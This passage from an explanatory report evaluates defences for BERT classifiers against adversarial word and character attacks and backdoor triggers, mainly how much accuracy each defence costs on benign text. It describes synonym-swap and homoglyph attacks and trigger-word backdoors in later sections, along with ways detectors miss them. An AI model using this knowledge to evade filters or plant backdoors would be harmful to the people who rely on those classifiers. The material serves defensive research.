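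Keller and colleagues tested how well the method restored 400 sentences. On sentences with one randomly chosen kind of alteration, such as missing vowels, phonetic spellings or look-alike letters, the restored text scored 0.68 for similarity of meaning to the original (higher is better), compared with 0.44 for Pyspellchecker and 0.38 for Pruthi and colleagues' corrector. The test did not include a classifier, so these scores don't show how many labels one would get right.

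On unaltered sentences, BERT-Defense introduced slightly more errors than Pyspellchecker and fewer than Pruthi and colleagues' corrector. The people Keller and colleagues paid to do the same task made slightly more errors than BERT-Defense, mostly in copying. These results can't be converted into clean accuracy, because an error in "the" matters less to most classifiers than an error in a name.

The errors are also harder to notice because the method favours fluent sentences. Given "Two larg dog runnin in some grass", it produced "a large dog running in some grass". It fixed the typos but also changed "Two" to "a" to agree with "dog". A dictionary checker would have kept "Two" because it was spelled correctly.

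BERT-Defense is also slow. It took about eight seconds per sentence on a 2017 graphics card, compared with 1.3 seconds for Pyspellchecker and 0.1 seconds for Pruthi and colleagues' corrector. At that speed, BERT-Defense would take about 22 hours to process 10,000 one-sentence messages. Newer hardware would be faster, but the method would still need two passes of BERT for each text.

### Replacing look-alike characters

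An attacker can also replace letters with characters that look the same. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks like the Latin "a" but has a different number in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. WordPiece therefore splits a word containing the Cyrillic letter differently or fails to recognise it.

Unicode's standard normalisation rules turn variants such as full-width letters into ordinary ones. They don't convert Cyrillic letters into Latin ones, so a defence also needs a table of look-alikes. Bhalerao and colleagues used Unicode's published table and added 38 character combinations that each resemble a letter, such as "/\" for "A". They also removed repeated separators, as in "t-e-x-t".

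The researchers tested both rules together on Facebook posts, using a BERT classifier that looked for posts asking for likes or comments. They measured AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random post that asks for likes or comments above a random post that doesn't, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On the original posts, AUC was 0.713 without the rules and 0.714 with them, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. After the researchers altered nearly every word, AUC was 0.612 without the rules and 0.649 with them. The rules recovered just over a third of the loss, which is reasonable given that they cover only five of the ten kinds of alteration in the test.

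Of the methods here, this one reduces performance on benign text the least, because ordinary English posts contain few look-alike characters and the rules rarely change anything. But some individual labels could change without changing the AUC, and the result may not apply to other kinds of text. One of the added combinations turns "()" into "o", so "print()" in a programming question would become "printo". Unicode's broader normalisation rules turn "10⁵" into "105". A look-alike table can also convert some letters of a Russian name and leave the others in Cyrillic. Converting only words that mix alphabets would prevent this last error.

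Removing accents matters less for the common "uncased" version of BERT, which already strips them. With a version that keeps accents, removing them could merge words that differ only in their accents, such as "resume" and "résumé".

### A separate corrector or a new input layer

Jezabek and Singh (2022), in *MockingBERT*, criticise both the word corrector and robust encodings for lowering accuracy on unaltered text. They argue that such methods work without any information about the classifier and must choose one reading of each word. For example, a corrector given "ct" must choose between "cat", "cut" and other words, and it passes only its choice to BERT, with no indication that other readings were possible.

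Their remedy replaces WordPiece and BERT's embedding table with a character-level neural network. The network learns from 64,000 sentences from books, many with added typos, to produce the embeddings that BERT would have received for the clean text. For an ambiguous typo, it can produce an embedding between those of the likely words, and BERT's later layers can then use context to interpret it. The fine-tuned classifier needs no retraining.

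Jezabek and Singh tested it on 500 texts from each of five datasets. Each cell gives accuracy on clean text, then accuracy when the attacker could put typos in up to ten words.

| Dataset | BERT alone | Robust encodings | MockingBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 88.0 / 60.6 | 78.6 / 72.0 | 86.8 / 70.6 |
| Film-review sentences, 2 labels | 91.4 / 42.2 | 75.8 / 72.6 | 86.2 / 57.0 |
| Film-review sentences, 5 labels | 56.2 / 5.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 | 51.6 / 10.8 |
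| Business reviews (Yelp), 2 labels | 95.2 / 71.2 | 90.4 / 86.4 | 95.2 / 88.6 |
| Business reviews (Yelp), 5 labels | 61.8 / 27.2 | 52.4 / 42.6 | 60.0 / 40.8 |

On the three sets of full reviews, MockingBERT loses at most 1.8 points on clean text and protects about as well as robust encodings. On single sentences it loses about five points and protects much less. It has a clear advantage if the attacker can also add or remove spaces, scoring 56.8% on the two-label sentences compared with 33.8% for robust encodings, which then do worse than BERT alone.

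The paper gives 4.6 points as the largest loss of accuracy on clean text, but this counts only the better of two versions of MockingBERT on each dataset. The version fitted to the fine-tuned classifier lost 7.2 points on the five-label sentences. With 500 texts per dataset, a loss of one or two points could be due to chance.

The criticism of separate correctors is only partly justified. It applies well to robust encodings, but Jezabek and Singh did not test Pruthi and colleagues' corrector. When Pruthi and colleagues tested it on film-review sentences, it lowered accuracy by half a point if it kept unknown words, much less than MockingBERT did on similar sentences. The two experiments used different attacks and test sets, so they don't show which method is better, but they give no reason to think a separate corrector must reduce accuracy more.

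A separate corrector is also practical because it can serve several classifiers, and staff can read its output to see which words it changed. MockingBERT outputs vectors, which nobody can check by eye. With robust encodings, the developer can reuse the codes across classifiers but has to fine-tune each classifier on them.

### Names, slang, dialect and non-native writing

The loss on news pairs is the only effect on names measured in these experiments, and it comes from one small test. None of the five papers reports separate results for slang, dialect or second-language writing.

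The way spelling correctors work suggests that they could harm accuracy on benign text with nonstandard spelling. A corrector trained on edited English may treat a dialect spelling as a typo of a standard word. It may shorten "goooood" to "good" and lose the emphasis, or change "labour" to "labor", which is harmless for sentiment classification but not for identifying where a text comes from. But people who write in a second language may make more ordinary misspellings, and correcting these could raise accuracy. Average accuracy on clean text would show only the net effect of these gains and losses.

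Since about 2020, research on misspellings has shifted from building correctors for models such as BERT to testing how well large language models handle misspelled text, so newer evidence is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Correctors remain common in commercial systems, where they clean the text before the main model processes it. The problem is more serious in medical text, because a rare drug name can be one or two letters away from another.

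## Rewriting the text or randomising its words

A spelling corrector can't undo an attack that swaps one correctly spelled word for another. Defences against such attacks either randomise the wording and take a vote among the classifier's predictions, or try to restore the original wording with a trained model or a dictionary of known substitutions.

### Swapping words at random

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) proposes a defence that makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each copy with random synonyms from a table, and chooses the label that most copies receive. In the film review from the first section, "rather beautiful" might become "rather lovely" in one copy and "rather attractive" in another. If an attacker has already swapped "beautiful" for an unusual synonym, the defence will probably swap it again, so the attacker's choice matters less. When the majority is large enough,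 a mathematical proof guarantees that no swap within the synonym table can change the result. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) notes that the method works with any classifier, whatever its internal structure.

On benign text, the vote gives the right label as long as most copies keep the meaning that matters, which depends on how close the replacements are. A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between the vectors $u$ and $v$ of two words:

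$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

In the vectors that these defences use, synonyms should score close to 1 and opposites close to 0.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested random word swaps with a similarity threshold of 0.5. They made eight copies of each text, replaced 40% of the words in each copy, excluding very common ones such as "the", and added up the classifier's scores for each label across the copies. They tested an ordinary BERT classifier and one also trained on texts with similar swaps. The table gives clean accuracy and the share of TextFooler attacks that succeeded, both in per cent.

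| Defence | News topics: clean | Attacks succeeding | Business reviews: clean | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 85.0 | 97.3 | 90.5 |
| Matching training only | 94.8 | 52.4 | 97.1 | 29.8 |
| Swapping and voting only | 87.9 | 10.3 | 94.5 | 6.1 |
| Both | 93.8 | 3.9 | 96.6 | 4.4 |

Swapping and voting lowers clean accuracy by about 0.7 points on both news and business reviews when the classifier has had matching training. If the defence is added to an existing classifier without that training, the loss is 6.7 points on news and 2.8 points on business reviews.

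A threshold of 0.5 also lets through many words that are not really synonyms. TextFooler uses the same threshold, and Hauser and colleagues asked people whether its substitutions preserved the meaning of a passage. Only 24% of the substitutions scored above 5 on a 1-to-7 scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The defence makes the same kind of substitution in benign text.

The protection figures in the table may be too high, because the researchers attacked the classifier first and added the vote afterwards. A real attacker would query the complete system. This doesn't affect the clean accuracy figures.

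Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020), in *FireBERT*, compared three ways of using such variation. The first swaps important words and combines the results for several copies. The second adds random noise to the vector of the most important word, and the third only trains the classifier on texts with swapped words. Clean accuracy was as follows:

| Defence | Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
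|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 90.6 |
| Swapping words and voting | 72.5 | 51.8 |
| Adding noise and voting | 75.7 | 88.4 |
| Training on swapped words | 82.7 | 90.0 |

The 51.8% accuracy on unaltered film reviews is about the same as random guessing, and Mein and colleagues could not explain it. The same defence scored 77.8% on reviews that TextFooler had altered, and it swapped only three words per copy. Hauser and colleagues swapped far more words in business reviews and lost less than three points. The low score is therefore more likely to come from a fault in the program or its settings than from a general weakness of swapping words. The 12-point loss on MNLI is more credible, because other defences also do badly on that task.

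### Voting on parts of the text

Sample Shielding deletes words instead of replacing them. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, took 100 random samples of each text, with 30% of its words or sentences in each sample. The classifier labelled every sample, and the majority label became the prediction. The defence relies on attackers changing as little of the text as possible. A single altered word is missing from about 70% of the samples, so it can affect only a minority of the votes.

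Each cell in the table gives BERT's clean accuracy, then its accuracy under TextFooler when the attacker did not know about the defence.

| Dataset | BERT alone | Sampling sentences | Sampling words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 91.3 / 1.0 | 91.5 / 78.1 | 86.8 / 74.4 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 100 / 5.9 | 98.6 / 74.8 | 93.5 / 69.9 |
| News topics (AG News) | 99.6 / 18.7 | 96.4 / 29.6 | 94.5 / 75.5 |

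Sampling whole sentences reduces clean accuracy less than sampling words, because each sentence keeps its grammar and BERT relies on context. But it gives little protection on AG News, where the average item has 43 words and therefore few sentences to sample. On short texts, the developer has to sample words to get useful protection, and accept a larger loss of accuracy on benign text.

The abstract says clean accuracy stays near its original level, which is a generous description of word sampling, since it lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 6.5 points. On Yelp, BERT alone labelled all 1,000 test reviews correctly, but it mislabelled 65 of them with word sampling and 14 with sentence sampling. The undefended scores of 100% and 99.6% are also unusually high. Other researchers report 92% to 96% for BERT on AG News, so these test texts may have been easier than usual.

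### Masking words and filling them in again

A third method hides random words and asks a masked language model to fill the gaps, in the hope that it will choose ordinary words. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, make ten copies of the text, mask some words in each and insert a few extra masks. BERT fills in the masks, and the defence averages the label probabilities over the ten copies. In the main version, one BERT model, trained on both tasks and on deliberately disturbed word vectors, fills the masks and classifies the text.

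This version lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.0% on film reviews and from 92.0% to 90.6% on news. In a smaller test on 100 film reviews, Li, Song and Qiu used separate models for filling and classifying. Clean accuracy stayed at 94% with several copies but fell to 87% with one. When they trained the same model for both tasks, a single copy scored 95%. A vote can make up for a bad replacement in one copy, and a classifier trained on masked text is less sensitive to such replacements. The scores in this test differ by only a few reviews, so this evidence is weak.

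The filling model tends to insert expected words, so it may replace rare ones. Li, Song and Qiu print four refilled copies of an altered review that mentions "powerboards", and two of them have "skateboards" instead. The classifier still labelled all four copies correctly because the review's sentiment did not depend on that word. The same replacement could cause a classifier that sorts messages by product to choose the wrong label.

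*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) makes 11 copies of the text, masks 30% of the words in each, and fills the masks with a model trained on text from the same dataset. A separate model classifies the copies, and the developer doesn't need to retrain it. Each copy has a 70% chance of keeping a given word, so the chance that most of the 11 copies keep it is about 92%. Sample Shielding keeps a given word in only 30% of its samples, which helps explain why MaskPure reduces accuracy less.

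Gietz and Kalita compared three ways of combining the predictions for the copies. The first averages the label probabilities, the second gives each label's share of the votes, such as 80% and 20%, and the third gives only the winner, as 100% and 0%. They also included RanMASK, which leaves the masks unfilled and trains the classifier on masked text. In the table, "typos" means DeepWordBug, an attack that alters letters, and "synonyms" means TextFooler with up to 50 candidates per word. Clean accuracy is given as a range where it differed between tests.

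| Defence | News: clean | Typos | Synonyms | Film reviews: clean | Typos | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9 | 37.1 | 16.5 | 92.7 | 33.4 | 0.9 |
| SAFER | 95.2 | 78.4 | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| RanMASK | 93.9–95.3 | 77.1 | 68.6 | not given | not given | not given |
| Text purification | 90.6 | not given | 34.9 | 93.0 | not given | 51.0 |
| MaskPure, average | 95.6–96.3 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 92.0 | 63.0 | not given |
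| MaskPure, vote shares | 95.6–96.0 | 79.2 | 69.3 | 91.0 | 71.0 | not given |
| MaskPure, winner only | 95.6–95.8 | 87.8 | 84.0 | 92.0–94.0 | 78.0 | 64.0 |

MaskPure had almost no measurable effect on clean accuracy for news. The film-review results are less conclusive because they come from only 100 reviews, and the same version scored 92% in one test and 94% in others.

The figures for the other defences come from earlier papers, which used different undefended classifiers. Text purification lost 1.4 points on news, falling from 92.0% to 90.6%. The loss looks like 5.3 points if the 90.6% is compared with the 95.9% scored by the BERT model listed beside it.

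The last two rows also show that part of the protection comes from hiding probabilities rather than from rewriting. A benign text gets the same label whether the system reports vote shares or only the winner. But TextFooler tracks the fall in the correct label's probability, and it can't measure partial progress if the system always reports 100% or 0%. Reporting only the winner was enough on its own to raise accuracy under the synonym attack on news from 69.3% to 84.0%. An organisation can hide its probabilities from outsiders without altering any text, and still use them internally for decisions such as which messages to send to staff.

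Refilling also lets a defence mask more words. On AG News, MaskPure's accuracy was 96.2% with 40% of words masked, 95.4% with half and 93.1% with 70%. When Hauser and colleagues masked words without refilling them, accuracy on the same dataset was 93.6% with 5% masked and 76.3% with 30%. RanMASK avoids this drop through training and still reached 91.1% with 90% of words masked, although that test used RoBERTa instead of BERT.

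### Restoring the original wording

The defences described so far change words without identifying which ones an attacker has altered. ATInteR, from *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023), is instead trained to reverse the alterations. It rewrites the input with T5, a language model that generates one text from another, and passes the result to an unchanged classifier.

To create training examples, the researchers ran TextFooler on the training texts and kept every intermediate step. If the attack turned "The child is at the beach" into "The youngster is at the beach" and then into "The youngster is at the shore", the rewriter would learn to turn both altered versions back into the first sentence. In symbols, if $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}_i$ is the version after $i$ changes and $T$ is the rewriter, the aim is:

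$$T(\hat{x}_i) = x \quad \text{for every step } i, \qquad T(x) = x$$

The second equation protects benign text. A rewriter trained only on texts that need correction could learn to correct every text, so the researchers also trained it to return unaltered sentences unchanged.

This training can teach the rewriter to leave alone only the kinds of text it has seen. T5 has to rewrite the whole message even when nothing needs changing, so it could miscopy a rare name or product code. Gupta and colleagues did not test this directly, but they applied a rewriter trained on film-review sentences to other datasets. On news, clean accuracy was 93.1%, compared with 94.7% for a rewriter trained on news. On a second set of film-review sentences, it was 84.2%, the same as without a defence. Most of the damage on benign text may therefore appear when the subject matter changes.

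A dictionary of known attacks can do a similar job without a second language model. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) repeatedly attacked classifiers of film reviews and recorded the word swaps that changed the label. For example, changing "brilliant" to "brainy" could make a classifier label a positive review as negative. When a text contains a word such as "brainy", the defence makes a copy with "brilliant" in its place. It then takes a vote among the classifier's labels for such copies and for the text as received. In a tie, it reverses the classifier's first answer, even if the text is benign.

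The defence had a clean accuracy of 91.9% on film reviews, compared with 87.3% to 90.2% for the four other defences the researchers tested. The paper gives no figure for the same BERT classifier without a defence, so it is unknown how much accuracy the defence loses. Enhos and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to word swaps that fool the classifier rarely doing so in reverse. For example, changing "brainy" to "brilliant" in an honest negative review usually leaves it classified as negative.

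This only holds if the dictionary fits the classifier. WordCNN, a simpler neural network, had a clean accuracy of 62.3% with a dictionary built from BERT and 90.5% with one built from WordCNN itself. The words restored using BERT's dictionary apparently harmed WordCNN's predictions. A new classifier therefore needs its own dictionary and a new measurement of clean accuracy.

### The same defences on four tasks

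Gupta and colleagues tested six defences, starting from the same BERT model for each task. Two mainly change the training. Adversarial training adds attacked texts, and SHIELD replaces BERT's last layer with several randomly combined classifiers. ADFAR randomises only suspicious texts. The table gives accuracy on unattacked text in per cent.

| Defence | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Film-review sentences (MR) | Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | News topics (AG News) |
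|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 94.9 |
| Adversarial training | 88.4 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 94.1 |
| SHIELD | 88.8 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| SAFER | 89.3 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 91.2 |
| Sample Shielding | 76.8 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 90.8 |
| ADFAR | 89.9 | 82.4 | 78.1 | 92.4 |
| ATInteR | 92.0 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 94.7 |

Sample Shielding lowers accuracy by 4.1 points on AG News and by 42.1 points on MNLI, where guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. Text length can't explain the difference, because accuracy falls by only 8 points on MR, where the sentences average 22 words, compared with 34 for the two sentences of an MNLI example combined.

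As with spelling correctors, the accuracy loss depends on how many words reveal the label. The sentences "The committee did not approve the budget" and "The committee approved the budget" contradict each other, but without "not" the second follows from the first. If each of 100 samples has a 30% chance of keeping "not", the chance that more than half of them keep it is about one in 100,000. Taking more samples doesn't help, because it makes a majority for the wrong answer even more likely.

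A news topic rarely depends on one word. Suppose a football report contains five words that each reveal the topic, such as "striker" and "league". The chance that a sample keeps at least one of them is:

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$$

Most samples then indicate the right topic, so the vote is almost certain to be correct. A short review sentence is in between, because a single word may express the whole opinion.

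Replacing words is less destructive than deleting them, but SAFER still loses 5.5 points on MNLI. In an example from Mein and colleagues, changing "extra" to "additive" in the second sentence, "I need a way to add something extra", made BERT answer "neutral" instead of "follows". They observe that one change can often move a pair to "neutral", but another random change almost never moves it back. Random swaps in benign pairs would therefore push many votes towards the same wrong answer.

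SAFER's losses in this table may be larger than necessary. Gupta and colleagues used 30 random candidates instead of the original 100 to save time. They also describe SAFER as leaving the classifier unchanged, whereas Goyal and colleagues' survey describes training the classifier on randomly altered sentences. If Gupta and colleagues skipped this training, that could explain why SAFER lost 3.7 points on news in their test, but its clean accuracy is only 0.7 points below undefended BERT in MaskPure's table. Hauser and colleagues found a similar gap between voting with and without matching training.

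ATInteR has the smallest losses, at most half a point. On the 872 sentences of the SST-2 validation set, the difference between 92.4% and 92.0% is four sentences, far too few to rule out chance. SAFER's gain of 1.3 points on MR could also be due to chance. But these are net figures, and the paper doesn't report how many correct answers ATInteR made wrong or how many wrong answers it corrected. The results also come from ATInteR's developers, so an independent test would be valuable.

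ATInteR's protection is modest on some tasks. On SST-2, 24.0% of texts resisted TextFooler, compared with 4.8% without a defence and 8.7% with SAFER. On news, the figure was 73.0%. Using a larger version of T5, with 3 billion parameters instead of 220 million, raised average resistance across five attacks on SST-2 from 29.4% to 45.9%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92%, so the main drawback of the larger model was the extra computing power it needed.

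The share of texts that resist an attack can be misleading when clean accuracy is low. On MNLI, 17.5% of texts resisted TextFooler with Sample Shielding and 16.1% with ATInteR. Such tests usually attack only texts that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. If this test did so, about 7% of all texts were still labelled correctly under attack with Sample Shielding and 13% with ATInteR.

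### Delay at prediction time

These defences also make benign users wait longer. On 100 clean and 100 altered texts, Gupta and colleagues measured an average of 95 milliseconds per text for ATInteR and 22 for SHIELD. Processing 10,000 messages in sequence would take about 16 minutes with ATInteR and four with SHIELD. Both are still far quicker than BERT-Defense, the spelling corrector that needed eight seconds per sentence on older hardware.

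ATInteR is slower because it runs a second language model before the classifier. Voting methods run the classifier many times. SAFER was the slowest defence in the test, even with the reduced number of candidates. MaskPure fills in and classifies 11 copies of the text, and Sample Shielding classifies 100 samples that together contain about 30 times as many words as the original. A graphics card can process many copies at once, so the delay need not grow in proportion to their number, but the organisation still pays for the extra computation.

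Hauser and colleagues found that four copies reversed nearly as many attacks as 32. For TextFooler attacks on news, four copies reversed 92.1% and 32 reversed 93.0%. A developer could therefore start with a few copies and add more only if that improves clean accuracy or protection.

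## Filtering by rarity or similarity

The rewriting defences treat every incoming text in much the same way, whereas a filter can leave most benign input unchanged. If a filter rejects a valid message, the sender may find out, but a wrongly deleted word is harder to notice because the message still gets a label.

### Deleting improbable words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, describe a filter that deletes backdoor triggers. Many triggers are rare, meaningless strings such as "cf", which make a sentence less fluent. ONION measures fluency by perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model that predicts each word from the words before it. If GPT-2 gives the words of an $n$-word text the probabilities $q_1$ to $q_n$, the perplexity is:

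$$p_0 = (q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n)^{-1/n}$$

The filter then removes each word in turn and calculates the perplexity of the rest, $p_i$. The suspicion score of word $i$ is the drop in perplexity:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. Take the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie", and suppose that its perplexity is 300. With invented figures, the scores of four of its words might be:

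| Word removed | Perplexity of the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| cf | 60 | 240 |
| 3D | 250 | 50 |
| really | 310 | −10 |
| movie | 340 | −40 |

A threshold of 100 deletes only "cf", while a threshold of 40 also deletes "3D", an ordinary word that is less expected than its neighbours.

Qi and colleagues choose the lowest threshold that maintains accuracy on a validation set of benign texts. They set no limit on how many ordinary words are deleted, as long as accuracy is unchanged. On film-review sentences, they found that the threshold hardly affected clean accuracy, while a lower threshold stopped more attacks.

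With a single threshold for all texts, the formula also makes ONION more likely to delete a rare word from a benign text that is short or written in an unusual style. Suppose a rare name is 10,000 times less probable than an ordinary word in its place, and nothing else in the text changes. In a 10-word message with a perplexity of 100, the name raises the perplexity by about 150. In a 40-word message with the same initial perplexity, it adds only about 26. But if the 40-word message is full of jargon or clumsy grammar and already has a perplexity of 400, the name adds about 104.

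The average loss of accuracy is small. On BERT classifiers without a backdoor, ONION lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points on film-review sentences (SST-2), 0.7 on tweets and 0.2 on news. Classifiers with a backdoor lost at most two points. When the trigger was a single rare word, ONION reduced the share of triggered film-review sentences that got the attacker's label from 100% to 38%.

For one backdoored BERT classifier, ONION deleted nothing from 1,297 of 1,821 benign film-review sentences (71.2%) and at least one ordinary word from each of the other 524. It deleted an average of 0.63 words per sentence across the whole set, or about two per affected sentence. Most of these words were rare. In one triggered sentence, about an actor's "jump from little screen to big", ONION deleted the word "screen" along with the trigger.

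The classifier's prediction can change only if a sentence loses words, so the whole loss of accuracy comes from the 524 sentences that do. Overall accuracy fell from 90.88% to 89.95%, a net loss of 17 correct answers, or about three points among those sentences. The true loss may be larger, because the paper also lists accuracy by the number of words deleted, and those figures average 87.8%. If they are right, the net loss is 56 correct answers, or about 11 points among the affected sentences.

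Qi and colleagues conclude that deleting ordinary words has little effect on accuracy. In their breakdown, however, BERT correctly labelled 90.3% of the sentences that the filter left intact and only 81.7% of the 524 that lost words. The filter may not have caused the whole gap, because sentences with rare words may be harder to classify anyway. Comparing BERT's accuracy on those 524 sentences with and without the deletions would show how much the filter contributed.

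### Deleting influential words

A trigger can change the label only if it strongly influences the classifier. *IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this influence, instead of rarity, to find triggers, and tests the filter mainly on BERT's standard uncased version.

IMBERT first classifies the text and treats the predicted label as correct. It then calculates each word's gradient norm, which measures how much a small change in the word's vector would change the classifier's loss (a number that is low when the classifier is confident). The simplest version of IMBERT deletes the three words with the largest gradient norms.

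This works badly on benign text, because the most influential words are usually the ones that rightly determine the label. In "a sometimes tedious film", the filter deletes "tedious", and BERT can no longer detect the opinion. On film-review sentences, the simple version lowered a backdoored classifier's clean accuracy by 16.6 points, from 92.4% to 75.8%. Masking the three words instead of deleting them lowered it by 15.3 points.

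He and colleagues reduced the damage with a second rule, which deletes one of these words only if its gradient norm is *below* 1. This may seem backwards, since the filter is looking for influential words. The reason is that a trigger makes the classifier extremely confident, which shrinks every gradient in the text. With two labels, the gradient norm of word $i$ is:

$$g_i = (1-p)\,\left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

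Here $p$ is the probability of the predicted label, $z$ is the gap between the two scores and $e_i$ is the word's vector. If the second factor stays the same, raising $p$ from 90% to 99.9% makes the gradient norm 100 times smaller. Most benign sentences in the test had gradient norms between 0 and 7, while the norms of triggered sentences clustered near zero.

With this rule, the same classifier lost 1.0 point of clean accuracy instead of 16.6, but the attacker's success rate rose from 36.7% to 60.4%. Part of the problem is that IMBERT isn't given the number of trigger words in each text. When it was given the exact number, clean accuracy was 92.4% and the attack succeeded 12.2% of the time.

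The rule also changes which benign texts lose words to those that BERT classifies most confidently, such as a review full of praise. Such a review often contains several words that point to the same label, which may be why losing a few does little harm. If BERT is very confident about a message whose label depends on one word, that message is at greater risk.

He et al. compared IMBERT with ONION and with translating each text into Chinese and back. The table gives results for film-review sentences, averaged over three runs. "Loss" is the drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, on a BERT classifier without a backdoor. The other columns give the attack success rate that remained after each defence, in per cent.

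| Defence | Loss | Rare-word triggers | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and back | 3.7 | 84.0 | 99.3 |
| ONION | 1.8 | 72.3 | 99.8 |
| IMBERT | 1.6 | 60.4 | 18.9 |

The difference in clean accuracy between ONION and IMBERT is too small to matter, since results varied by up to half a point between runs. ONION stopped far fewer rare-word attacks here than in the test by its developers, Qi and colleagues, where 38% of attacks succeeded. A likely reason is that Qi and colleagues inserted one trigger word into each of these sentences, while He and colleagues inserted one, three or five. If a text contains several strange words, removing one leaves the others, and perplexity stays high. ONION also misses inserted sentences, because removing any one word from a fluent sentence does little to lower perplexity.

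### Replacing rare words and checking confidence

Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), the filter by Mozes and colleagues discussed earlier, evaluates each text as a whole. Its developers tested it on RoBERTa and two simpler neural networks, but not on BERT. They noticed that attacks that substitute correctly spelled words tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When PWWS, a program that substitutes synonyms, attacked RoBERTa, the replaced words typically occurred about 1,000 times in the film reviews used for training, and their substitutes about 80 times.

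FGWS tries to reverse this change. It looks up each word's frequency in the training data and selects the words below a frequency threshold. For each of these it gathers synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and words with similar vectors. It then substitutes the most frequent candidate, provided that this is more common than the original word. Finally, it classifies both versions and rejects the text if the probability of the original prediction drops by more than a second threshold, $\gamma$:

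$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

$X$ is the text as received, $X'$ is the version with commoner words, and $y$ is the label that the classifier gave $X$.

In one example, an attack replaced "smart" and "sweet" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" with "impertinent" and "odoriferous". RoBERTa then classified the review as negative with a probability of 56.3%. FGWS changed the two rare words back to the originals, and the probability of "negative" fell to about 0.1%, a drop of 56 points that strongly suggests an attack.

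A benign text can cause a smaller drop in confidence. Suppose a critic calls a film "mawkish" and the classifier assigns "negative" a probability of 0.90. If FGWS replaces the word with the milder "sentimental", the probability might fall to 0.55. The classifier labels both versions correctly, but with $\gamma$ at 0.3 the filter rejects the review. Rare words that express a shade of meaning are therefore likely to cause false positives. A rare word does not trigger the filter if its common synonym makes the prediction more confident.

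With $\gamma$ set by the 10% false-positive allowance described earlier, FGWS detected these shares of successful attacks on RoBERTa, in per cent.

| Attack | Film reviews (IMDb) | Film-review sentences (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms for random words | 83.5 | 61.3 |
| Most damaging synonyms for random words | 92.0 | 74.7 |
| Genetic search | 81.5 | 57.0 |
| PWWS | 76.4 | 65.6 |
| **Unaltered texts flagged** | 9.3 | 11.4 |

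The best result, 92.0%, was against the attack that the researchers also used to choose the frequency threshold. Against the other three attacks on full reviews, the filter detected 76% to 84%. On single sentences it detected fewer attacks and flagged slightly more benign texts. A short text has few words to support its label, so replacing one can easily change the classifier's confidence. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discriminate Adversarial Examples by Sensitivity Inconsistency in IoHT Systems*, noticed a similar problem while designing a detector that they tested on BERT and other models. If a test only checks whether removing an important word changes the label, it wrongly flags many normal texts, especially short ones.

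For benign users, it can be better to classify the rewritten text than to reject the original. When Mozes and colleagues rewrote unattacked text before classifying it, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.2 points on full reviews and by 1.8 points on sentences, from 94.9% to about 93.1%. Rejecting 11.4% of the sentences instead would leave at most 88.6% accepted and correctly labelled, or about 84% if the rejected sentences were no harder to classify than the rest. On sentences attacked with PWWS, rewriting raised accuracy from 57.4% to 78.2%. An organisation with no staff to read rejected messages may therefore prefer to use FGWS to rewrite text rather than reject it.

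### Measuring distance from known clean texts

In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) look for backdoor triggers in BERT's internal vectors instead of in the text's words. Their filter, DAN, relies on a backdoored classifier representing triggered texts very differently from clean ones. They tested it mainly on BERT's standard uncased version, but also on the related models RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

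The filter needs a set of texts known to be clean. After each of BERT's twelve layers, it takes the vector of the special marker at the start of the text and calculates the average vector, $c_i^j$, for each label $j$. It also estimates how much clean texts usually vary around these averages, described by a matrix $\Sigma_i$. For a new text $x$ with the vector $f_i(x)$ in layer $i$, the distance to the nearest average is:

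$$M_i(x) = \min_j \,(f_i(x)-c_i^j)^T\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,(f_i(x)-c_i^j)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It gives less weight to deviations in directions where clean texts vary more.

Distances have different scales in different layers, so in each layer DAN subtracts the average distance of clean texts, $\mu_i$, and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma_i$. If clean texts in some layer have an average distance of 800 and a standard deviation of 200, a text at 1,200 scores 2 and a text at 3,000 scores 11. A text's final score is its highest across the twelve layers. Using one layer is unreliable because the best layer depends on the attack. In one comparison of four attacks, the filter missed an average of about 70% of triggered texts when it used only the last layer and 0.8% when it used all twelve.

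The researchers use 80% of the clean texts to estimate the averages and $\Sigma_i$ and the other 20% to estimate $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. If they used the same texts for both, the filter would be more likely to flag benign users' texts, because the texts that define the averages lie unusually close to them and new clean texts would seem too far away by comparison.

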